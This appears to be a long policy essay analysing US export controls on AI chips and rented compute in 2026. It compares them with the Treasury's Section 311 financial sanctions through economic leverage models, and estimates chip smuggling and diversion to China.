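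For years these rules did not cover renting. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud is not an export, and it took the same view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that nobody could legally ship to China and rent them to Chinese companies.

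A government can close this gap by regulating the service, as the cloud proposal would, or by regulating the chip according to who will use it. Regulating the service works only on providers the government has power over. Regulating the chip reaches any provider in the world that uses American chips, but it has little effect unless the provider needs to buy or move chips. BIS chose to regulate the chip in November 2026. Its control covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it seems not to apply to a data centre inside the United States, whose chips stay in the country. The unfinished cloud rule would have covered that case.

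The third option is to restrict model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying for the compute that trained it. The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the November 2026 rule scrapped that control. It would have been of limited use against a whole country, because it did not apply to models whose developers publish the weights, and a Chinese company could still send questions to an American model without holding a copy. A government also cannot recover stolen weights, whereas it can at least cut off servicing for a smuggled chip.

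### The data-centre control of November 2026

Under the new control described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to firms headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP.

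An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, since 94 of them come to about 11.9 million. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, it takes only about 330 chips.

That is a small amount for a leading AI developer but a large one for almost anybody else. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A cluster just under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months. So the threshold would not stop a Chinese firm from training a model of 2024 quality on rented chips, but a cluster that size would be far too small to train a leading model of 2026.

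Suppose a Japanese company has 2,000 H100s on order for a data centre in Osaka and plans to rent 500 to a Chinese AI developer and 300 to a Chinese games company. If BIS counts the two customers together, they would have 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, and a seller that knew of the plan would need a licence. If BIS counts them separately, neither reaches the threshold and the sale needs no licence. The law firms' summaries differ on this point. Morrison Foerster describes compute provided to "companies" from D:5 countries, while the Wiley alert describes compute provided to "an entity".

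Some other features make the control hard to escape:

- **Later changes of use count.** If the Osaka company buys its chips for Japanese customers and switches 800 of them to Chinese customers two years later, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export.
- **Mixing the chips into a foreign product doesn't help.** Export rules usually ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign-made item. This control has no such allowance.
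- **Linked data centres count as one.** These are sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system.

"Knowledge" in export law also includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller who avoids finding out is treated as knowing. Johnson quotes a requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including whether people in the countries concerned own them directly or indirectly.

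The obvious way around the threshold is to split the work between sites. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centres, for a total of 7,500. These would be poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running a finished model, since each user's question can go to a different site. The control therefore restricts training more than use. That matches the rule's stated aim, which concerns training advanced models, though developers are using more and more of their compute to run them.

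Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves D:5 customers from the rest. Some companies may find it simpler to stop serving Chinese customers, as US banks stopped serving small foreign banks. A fixed threshold makes this more likely over time, because as chips improve, more ordinary customers, such as a Chinese carmaker testing its software, will need 12 million TPP. BIS will have to raise the threshold or accept that the control will cover more of them.

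### The five countries, the exemptions and the deadlines

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with no minimum quantity like the data-centre threshold. It also restored the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include much of Central Asia and the Gulf as well as China. The five newly listed countries were all in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, so the administration in effect dropped the three tiers and then restored part of the second for the countries where it most expected leaks.

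If the company in the Osaka example built in Malaysia instead, it would need a licence for all 2,000 chips, even if it had no Chinese customers. An American company building there would not need one, because the rule excludes buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The exclusion applies only if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

There is a case for trusting US companies more, because American officials can inspect and punish them more easily. But this exclusion gives American cloud companies a large commercial advantage over local ones in countries whose help the United States needs to catch smugglers. American companies are still subject to the data-centre control, so an American data centre in Malaysia can get its chips without a licence but would need one to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms.

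(There is a less blunt way to do this. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a procedure for approving a data centre abroad in advance, so that its suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. A Malaysian company can pass that sort of test, while it cannot become American.)

The rule also exempts recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems use many AI chips and have little military value, but the same chips can train a language model the next day. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, needs compute for both, and a data centre that rents chips to such a company may have no good way to check which one it is using them for.

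Data centres that were already providing significant compute to D:5 firms have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". This wording reflects the weakness of regulating compute rental through controls on chips. A data centre that already has all its chips has no pending export to block, so the main threat is that it will not get any more. That is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep up with its competitors, but it would not deter one that is content to run its current chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also thinks the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals are open to challenge.

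Shipments already on their way had a conditional 30-day grace period. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, including objections to the threshold and requests to clarify it, but the rule applies in the meantime.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. This is very unusual. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury also runs Section 311, and the threats against countries that tolerate evasion resemble its methods. But there is no public evidence that anyone had Section 311 in mind, and in form the rule is an ordinary export control. One practical risk is that BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted and that is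 ambiguous about how to count customers.

### The easing for H200 chips

Ten months earlier, the same administration had loosened export controls on AI chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory, is within those limits, as is AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900.

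The exporter must also meet a list of conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports to China will not delay any American order.
- Shipments to China and Macau total no more than half of what the company has shipped to US customers of the same chip.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples in the United States before export.
- The buyer checks its own customers and keeps unauthorised users from renting the chips.
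- The application lists any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The volume limit, set at half of a chip's US sales, is less strict than it looks because Americans buy so many of these chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that China could acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress (2026), another think tank, put the ceiling at up to a million chips, about four times the compute that China could manufacture for itself that year. The limit also rules out weaker chips designed only for the Chinese market, because they have no US sales. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* concludes that the conditions favour Nvidia and AMD over smaller makers.

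The easing covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary wants the same H200s, BIS still presumes it will deny the license. A country-wide restriction usually sets the tightest limits on the target's own territory. The easing does the opposite because chips sent directly from the United States pass through American testing and the government can collect its 25% fee on them.

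The two rules are hard to reconcile, though, as a way of limiting Chinese compute. The January rule could let in nearly 1,200 times the amount at which the November rule begins to restrict a foreign data centre. The best defence is that the November rule also covers chips much better than the H200. China cannot buy those chips but could previously rent them. However, a rule meant mainly to keep the best chips from Chinese firms could have set its threshold by chip type and left H200 rentals unrestricted.

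### The five special measures and their compute counterparts

Most of what Treasury can order under Section 311 now has some equivalent in compute policy, in force or proposed.

| Section 311 measure | Compute counterpart | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep records and report transactions | Monthly reports on chips sent to American firms in the five countries (in force); reports of foreigners' large training runs (proposed, basis since revoked) | Officials receive more reports than they can read |
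| 2. Find out who really owns an account | Checks on a customer's ultimate parent (in force); identification of anyone with 25% of a cloud customer (proposed) | Sellers miss a disguised Chinese buyer or refuse a Volvo |
| 3. Identify people who use payable-through accounts | Foreign resellers of US cloud services verify their own customers (proposed) | Customers move to providers outside US reach |
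| 4. Identify customers behind correspondent accounts | H200 applicants list the buyer's remote users from eight places (in force) | The list is accurate on the day of the application and not afterwards |
| 5. Close accounts or attach conditions | Licence for data centres above 12 million TPP (in force); ban on cloud accounts from a whole country (proposed) | Customers split their work, or suppliers leave a whole region |

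The cloud proposal contains the most detailed version of the first four. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account, and keep the records for two years after the account was last used or closed. They would have 30 days to drop a foreign reseller that failed to run such checks. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American providers. The higher figure adds the country's 1,812 telecommunications resellers to the original 25. If the true number is closer to 25, compute would be about as easy to supervise at the American end as dollar accounts are.

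The main difference is that Section 311 lets Treasury order record-keeping against a country as a milder alternative to closing its accounts, while reporting duties in the export rules are mostly a condition of an exception to a licence requirement. An American firm gets chips in Malaysia in return for reports, and a Chinese firm may get H200s if the application lists its remote users. The United States has not tried a rule that only requires reports on a country's use of compute. Such a rule would not slow anyone down, but officials would learn from it how much compute the target was renting before they had to choose a number like 12 million.

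## Estimating how much leverage the designating country has

A government can copy every clause of Section 311 and achieve little if the target can easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Leverage here means the loss a target suffers when it has to switch to its next best supplier. A neighbour that supplies all of a country's wheat has little leverage if wheat from elsewhere costs only slightly more.

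A sender trying to coerce the target can demand any concession that would hurt the target less than the cutoff, so this loss is the upper limit on the demand. A sender trying to constrain the target imposes the cutoff in order to cause the loss.

### From trade shares to network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) set out the basic idea that power comes from asymmetries in trade. His *Beyond asymmetry* (1978) looks back on the book. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large one, and those goods make up 1% of the large country's imports. Either could stop the trade, but only the small country would have to find new customers for half its exports. Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade across more partners, and he designed an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was.

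He also described a "supply effect", in which trade strengthens a country directly by adding to its stocks of goods it needs. A column at interest.co.nz describes the same effect in today's stockpiling and in the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. AI chips have both effects, because a country that buys them comes to depend on the seller but also keeps the chips.

The size of a country's trade deficit with another has almost no effect on its leverage over that country, though politicians often treat deficits as a source of leverage. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) measures power using the whole network of suppliers, allowing buyers to switch between them, and finds that eliminating the trade imbalance between two countries hardly changes the balance of power between them.

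Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked at networks instead of pairs of countries. Many global networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs handle most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). Lawfare describes both uses of SWIFT. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT records to find people funding terrorists, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pushed SWIFT into disconnecting Iranian banks.

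Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub as leverage only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority. The United States meets both conditions for chips, since Nvidia is American and BIS can impose controls without advance notice. But the United States can deny chips far more easily than it can monitor them.

### A formula for leverage

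Hirschman's index ignores how easily a buyer could switch. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, have a measure that includes this. They call the country making the threats the hegemon. If it controls a share ω of some input that the target imports, and withdraws it, the price of the imported input is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

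where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when buyers can easily switch between foreign suppliers and low when they can't. For financial services they use 1.78, from an earlier study, and for everything else 6.

Take two market shares, 80% and 90%. With σ at 1.78, the exponent is 1 / 0.78, or about 1.28. A hegemon with 80% of the supply can raise the price 5^1.28 = 7.9 times, and one with 90% can raise it 10^1.28 = 19 times. (Nobody would literally pay these prices. They stand for how badly the remaining suppliers fill the gap.)

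The target can also fall back on its own suppliers, and finance is only a small part of what it buys. The loss to its firms, as a share of their profits, is therefore

power = β/(1 − β) × s × 1/(1 − η) × ln(1 − f + f × (1 − ω)^((η − 1)/(σ − 1)))

with a second term of the same form for all other goods and services. Here s is the share of spending that goes on finance, which is 5% in the average country, and f is the part of that which goes abroad, 17%. η is the ease of switching between foreign and home suppliers, which Clayton and colleagues set at half of σ. β measures how fast output rises with inputs, and they set it at 0.8. Putting these averages into the formula gives the following losses from finance alone, in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small.

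| Hegemon's share of foreign finance (ω) | Price of foreign finance multiplied by | Loss of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 22% (United States alone) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 78% (United States and allies) | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 19 | 11.5 |
| 99% | 366 | 26 |

Moving from 10% to 20% of the market would add about half a point of power, moving from 80% to 90% would add nearly four, and moving from 90% to 99% would add about fifteen. Allies therefore add more power than their market share suggests. In 2019, the United States controlled an average of 22% of foreign finance alone and 78% with its allies, a group that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Including the allies raises its share about 3.5 times and its power over six times.

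Finance accounts for about two-fifths of the allied group's total power on these averages, although it is only a twentieth of what countries spend. This is the main empirical result, and it helps to explain why the United States uses financial sanctions so often. Profits are about a fifth of national income in this set-up, so losing 7.2% of profits means losing only about 1.4% of GDP.

The result depends heavily on σ, which economists find hard to estimate. If σ were 3 instead of 1.78, the allied group's financial power would fall from 7.2 to 2.2. The formula also describes only the medium run, when firms have rearranged their purchases but nobody has had time to build a new financial system. It leaves out the panic of the first weeks and the adaptation over the following decade.

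### Applying the formula to AI chips

Of the 14 countries that Clayton and colleagues chart for 2019, the United States has the least power over China, because a large economy can make much of what it needs. But their broad categories can hide a chokepoint in a single product, as they acknowledge, and AI chips are an obvious candidate.

They do not estimate power for AI chips, but their formula becomes quite simple in this case. If the United States and its allies control all the foreign supply, ω is 1, and the target can only turn to its own chipmakers. Provided those make a reasonable substitute (η above 1), the cost of compute is multiplied by

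(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (η − 1))

where f is the foreign share of the target's compute. For China, f is somewhere between a half and four-fifths, depending on the year and the rules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's main source of computing power, at least on paper, after Nvidia paused its official exports. That puts f at about half. On the other hand, the Institute for Progress reckoned that the January 2026 rule could let in four times as much compute as China could make that year, which would put f at 80%.

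If η is 2, a complete cutoff would multiply the cost of compute by 2 in the first case and by 5 in the second. If η is 3, it would multiply the cost by 1.4 and 2.2. Nobody seems to have estimated η for AI chips, and these calculations treat shares of compute as shares of spending, so they only show how much the result depends on the two unknowns. Still, they suggest that the controls since 2022 have already reduced America's leverage over China, and that selling H200s would restore some of it.

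### How the threat wears out

Clayton and colleagues also work out what other countries do when they expect threats. Their basic model, in which the hegemon provides a global payment service and each country has a weaker one at home, runs in three stages:

1. Each government sets policy for its own banks, for instance by taxing one service or subsidising another.
2. The hegemon makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and any bank that refuses loses access.
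3. The banks do business with whatever services they still have.

At the second stage, the hegemon can raise its demand until the bank barely prefers to accept, leaving the bank no better off than if it had relied on the home service from the start. The bank's government anticipates this, and also knows that every payment sent through the hegemon's system takes business away from the home system, which works less well with fewer users. The government's best policy is therefore to ban the hegemon's service and subsidise its own. Every government reasons the same way, and all of them end up worse off than they would be without threats.

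Clayton and colleagues call this complete break-up an extreme result of a simple model, but the same tendency appears in their general version. They also find that the hegemon can remedy it by committing to limits on its coercion. Other countries can then risk depending on it, and both sides gain. Section 311's published factors are a weak commitment of this sort. With its rule of November 2026, the United States does nearly the opposite, since it threatens third countries for tolerating evasion without telling them exactly what would satisfy it.

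A target can weaken the hegemon's power without replacing the whole service, because that power falls steeply once the hegemon's share drops below 90%. Clayton and colleagues use Russia as an example. The allied group's share of Russia's foreign financial services fell from about 93% before 2014 to about 84%, and they estimate that this, together with lower Russian spending on foreign finance, roughly halved the group's financial power over Russia. They suggest that the loss may partly explain why the 2022 sanctions had less effect than expected. But the data are poor, since much of the series is estimated to fill gaps in reporting, and another dataset shows the allied share falling only slightly.

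The same process shows some signs of happening worldwide, but slowly. CIPS, China's yuan payment system, handled 182.8 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026 (凤凰网 [Phoenix, a Chinese news site], 2026, *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动*). At that pace, the year's total would be about a quarter higher than in 2024. The governor of China's central bank put the yuan's share of global payments at 6–7% when CIPS and transfers inside banks are included, compared with 3–4% in SWIFT's data (Ding, 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*).

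In *Features and Fragilities of the International Monetary System*, Prasad (2026) finds that sanctions have hardly reduced the dollar's share of SWIFT payments outside the euro zone (59%) or of trade finance (82%). Most of China's big trading partners still use SWIFT, so CIPS, China's own payment system, may not change this much. Prasad attributes the dollar's staying power to the lack of a good alternative. Payment systems are also hard to leave because different uses of the dollar reinforce one another. The economist Joseph Abadi argued, in work that the New York Fed (2026) summarises, that firms invoice in dollars partly because they borrow in dollars, and that central banks hold dollars partly because firms do both.

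Chips depend much less on network effects than payment systems do. A Chinese chip works whether or not anyone else buys one, whereas a rouble payment system is nearly useless until foreigners join it. Software is the exception, since most AI code is written for Nvidia hardware and improves as more people use it. A government that can make decent chips can therefore leave the American system on its own, though making them is much harder than writing payment software.

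### Dollar clearing and compute compared

The comparison comes out differently for chips that the target buys and for compute that it rents.

| Feature | Dollar clearing | Bought chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A handful of US banks, with the Federal Reserve behind them | Nvidia, a few rivals, and the target's own makers | Five large US firms and many smaller ones abroad |
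| Governments needed | The United States; the EU as well for SWIFT | The United States for its own chips; several more to hold back substitutes | The United States for its own firms; others for foreign firms that already have chips |
| When the loss comes | Within days | Over years | Within days |
| What the target keeps | Nothing | Every chip already delivered | The models it has finished training |
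| What officials can see | Most dollar payments | Very little after delivery | Customers' identity and usage, if providers check |

The supply of AI compute is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled and rented chips. Besides market share, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) considers switching costs, inventories, the time a buyer needs to approve a new supplier and the time it takes to build a factory. Inventories help the target, while the other factors delay a replacement. Dependence is also partly mutual, though China is more exposed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply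 of semiconductors of all kinds.

The US Treasury can close correspondent accounts without other governments' agreement, and the United States can likewise stop Nvidia's sales by itself. But its leverage depends on how good the next best supplier is. To keep Chinese factories from becoming a good alternative, Washington needs cooperation from the countries that make chipmaking machines and memory, chiefly the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. CSIS (2025) found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or of the American rule covering goods made abroad with US technology. They can usually introduce some controls of their own, so the obstacle is often a lack of willingness or enforcement staff rather than a lack of legal authority.

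The United States can press either a foreign firm or its government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares the two, with the Dutch toolmaker ASML as an example. Each firm considers only its own losses, and ignores that its compliance makes refusing less attractive to everyone else, so firms often give in under less pressure than a government would. But a government has more to lose, because the hegemon can threaten one industry to change what another does. In the model, the hegemon does better to target the government when the conduct at issue does the hegemon great harm. That fits chipmaking tools, where the US government cares far more about the outcome than about ASML's sales.

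A country cut off from a payment service loses it at once, but a country cut off from new AI chips keeps those it has installed, so its loss starts at zero and grows as everyone else expands. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a country's stock had been on course to grow at that rate and all new supply stopped, it would have 40% of what it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16% after two. China's share of world compute has been falling, so its stock has been growing more slowly than that and its loss would also build up more slowly.

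The loss from a chip ban starts small and grows until the target's own production catches up, while bank sanctions usually do their worst damage in the first months. The slow start is a serious drawback for coercion because it gives the target time to look for substitutes before it feels much pressure to concede. It matters less when the aim is to constrain the target, as long as the sender begins early enough.

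China's stock of chips also weakens a common argument for selling it more, that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The argument has support in the model of Clayton and colleagues, in which the hegemon gains power by making its own service attractive and discouraging home alternatives. The hegemon gives up nothing by doing this with payment services, because it can withdraw them, but selling chips hands over part of what a later cutoff would be meant to deny. The Institute for Progress calculated in 2025 that three Chinese firms' orders for H20 chips, worth over $16 billion, would more than double China's stock of that chip.

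Almost every dollar payment leaves a record at a US bank, but chip controls produce no comparable record. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls do not themselves enable officials to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, or stop the target from getting the same compute through the cloud, yet the controls depend on all three abilities.

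Rented compute is much closer to banking. Cloud companies already hold customers' billing details and data on how heavily their machines are used, though they usually can't see the work itself, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that, above a certain amount of compute, providers should verify who owns each customer and report those that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. This closely resembles Treasury's milder special measures.

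### Banks that drop clients and sellers that lobby

Section 311 works as well as it does because US banks want to drop the foreign banks it targets, often before the rule is final. In 2024 Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. If a small foreign bank brings in $10,000 of profit a year, a US correspondent bank should drop it once the yearly risk of a fine that size exceeds one in 130,000.

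For a chip seller, by contrast, the profit from restricted sales can exceed the fine. If half of the $16 billion of H20 orders had been profit, a fine as large as TD Bank's would have taken about a sixth of that profit, even if the seller had been certain to be fined. New limits on the H20 did cost Nvidia a lot. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that they would reduce its sales by $8 billion in a single quarter.

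A listed company like Nvidia is unlikely to smuggle chips itself, since BIS could stop its other exports. It pursues its interests legally instead, by designing chips that fit just under each limit and by lobbying. In December 2024, weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule came out, technology industry groups expressed "profound concern" in a letter to the White House (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) accepted limits on China and Russia but called the rule as a whole "overdesigned, yet underinformed". US banks would be unlikely to lobby like this on behalf of Nauru.

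The US government earns revenue from some of these sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* describes a 25% tariff on certain chips on their way to China. On orders of $16 billion, the tariff would raise $4 billion. Treasury earns nothing from a foreign bank's correspondent account, so it gives up no revenue by closing one.

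Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, which weakens this contrast. A seller that turns away a Chinese customer can often sell the same chip to an American one, and a cloud company can rent a departing Chinese tenant's capacity to someone else. Nvidia lost so much on the H20 partly because it had designed the chip for China and few others wanted it. While the shortage lasts, sellers should resist a ban on chips that sell everywhere less than a ban on chips made for one market. If supply catches up, their resistance will grow.

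Smaller data centre operators in third countries are the companies that most resemble banks, because they need Nvidia's next chips much as a bank in Kyrgyzstan needs its dollar account. A Malaysian operator with a few Chinese tenants may well drop them before any rule requires it to.

### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for treating compute like dollar access is that the substitute, Chinese chips, is poor. Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones, argued in 2025 that chip controls would have the most leverage if the government applied them immediately, while Chinese chips were still inferior. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited press reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, and concluded that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative "for the foreseeable future". Large buyers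 are also hard to hide. CNAS (2024) noted that training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands to tens of thousands of restricted chips, which makes enforcement fairly practical, though many specialised military or scientific models need far fewer.

The best argument against it is that a country can make its own chips and keep them. Research cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes Chinese firms "designing out" American parts, which permanently lowers f in the formula. Huawei passed Nvidia in China within a year of the committee's letter, but this is weaker support than it seems, because it happened when Nvidia's sales stopped and reflected a change in quantity more than quality. Epoch AI also cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in use.

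Section 311 is a good comparison for restrictions on countries with no chip industry, such as Malaysia or Brazil, because they depend on a few American suppliers and their main alternative, China, is short of chips itself. For restrictions on China, the comparison works for rented compute. It mostly fails for purchased chips, because the loss comes slowly, the sellers want the business and China has its own chip industry. Restrictions on rented compute may also lead to chip purchases. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Malaysia will look for the next best supplier, and under the January 2026 rule that may be Nvidia, selling H200s to China with a licence from the same government that ended the rental.

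## Forecasting diversion through smuggling, rental and third countries

A country-wide restriction can only take away compute that the target would otherwise have had. By late 2026 China was getting a good deal of American compute through routes that the rules already forbade or did not yet cover. A forecast needs to estimate how much compute each route carries and how much of that would arrive some other way once the route closed. Researchers have put a lot of work into the first estimate and very little into the second.

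Diversion takes three main routes. Smugglers buy chips through companies outside China and send them to buyers inside it. Chinese firms have foreign subsidiaries buy chips and use them abroad, which has required a licence since November 2023. Chinese firms also rent chips in data centres owned by others, which was generally legal until 19 November 2026. The subsidiary and rental routes are hard to tell apart, because a nominally independent data centre company may depend on a Chinese customer's money, and the published estimates do not count subsidiaries separately.

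### Counting smuggled chips

CNAS (2025), which most later estimates build on, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China across 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers separately estimated how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many were sold to buyers in China, since every smuggled chip must go through both steps.

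For the first estimate, they added up every diversion alleged in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling has become public. The median estimate was 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave 700,000.

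The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance, because both ranges span roughly a factor of ten. Two cases also make up nearly 90% of the itemised total of allegations, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents attributed to the server maker Supermicro and 111,000 to the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Nvidia now says it has found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, the total falls by more than a third.

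Still, the median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is large compared with China's other sources. The 300,000 chips allegedly smuggled equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so those sources come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the median, smuggled chips would therefore be a little over a third of all the AI compute physically in the country. At the top of the range, they would be more than half.

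Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute roughly tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and buyers turned to the grey market. Forecasts of a tighter rule's effect should allow for it raising the price smugglers can charge.

### What 1.5 gigawatts amounts to

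The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. In November 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. It comes from a supply-chain model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check most of the calculations.

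Converting power into H100-equivalents takes an assumption about which chips they are. A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip. One with eight of the newer B200s draws about 14.3, or 1.79 per chip, and by TPP each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. So 1.5 gigawatts comes to

all H100s: 1,500,000 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

all B200s: 1,500,000 ÷ 1.79 × 2.3 ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

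An even split of the power gives about 1.5 million. These figures assume that the servers alone draw 1.5 gigawatts at full load. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and other overheads that add 30%, the estimates fall by nearly a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the same 1.5 gigawatts into up to 1.5 million chips, or one per kilowatt. A B200 processor draws about a kilowatt by itself, so this conversion leaves no power for the rest of the server.

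The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is about twice Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a later SemiAnalysis article, repeats the estimate and adds some public evidence that 2026 was a big year for diversion. China's customs office records where goods were made, while Taiwan's records where they were shipped. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China therefore counts it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

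Much of that gap is legal trade, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence of diversion. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is 27,500 servers, which would hold the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s if each contained eight B200s.

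Some of the $11 billion could be H200s that the United States licensed, since China would also record those as Taiwanese. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, which would be worth $1 billion to $2 billion. Adding 500,000 to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives nearly 1.2 million, at the bottom of the range for 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues think re-exports from the United States are the largest source of all, and these would account for some of the remainder. A total of a million or more by late 2026 seems likely, though nobody has confirmed it.

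### Rented compute

Rented compute is harder to count because no chip crosses a border. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis reported in early 2025 that developers in Malaysia were building about 3 gigawatts of data centres, as much as Meta used worldwide for all its traffic in early 2024.

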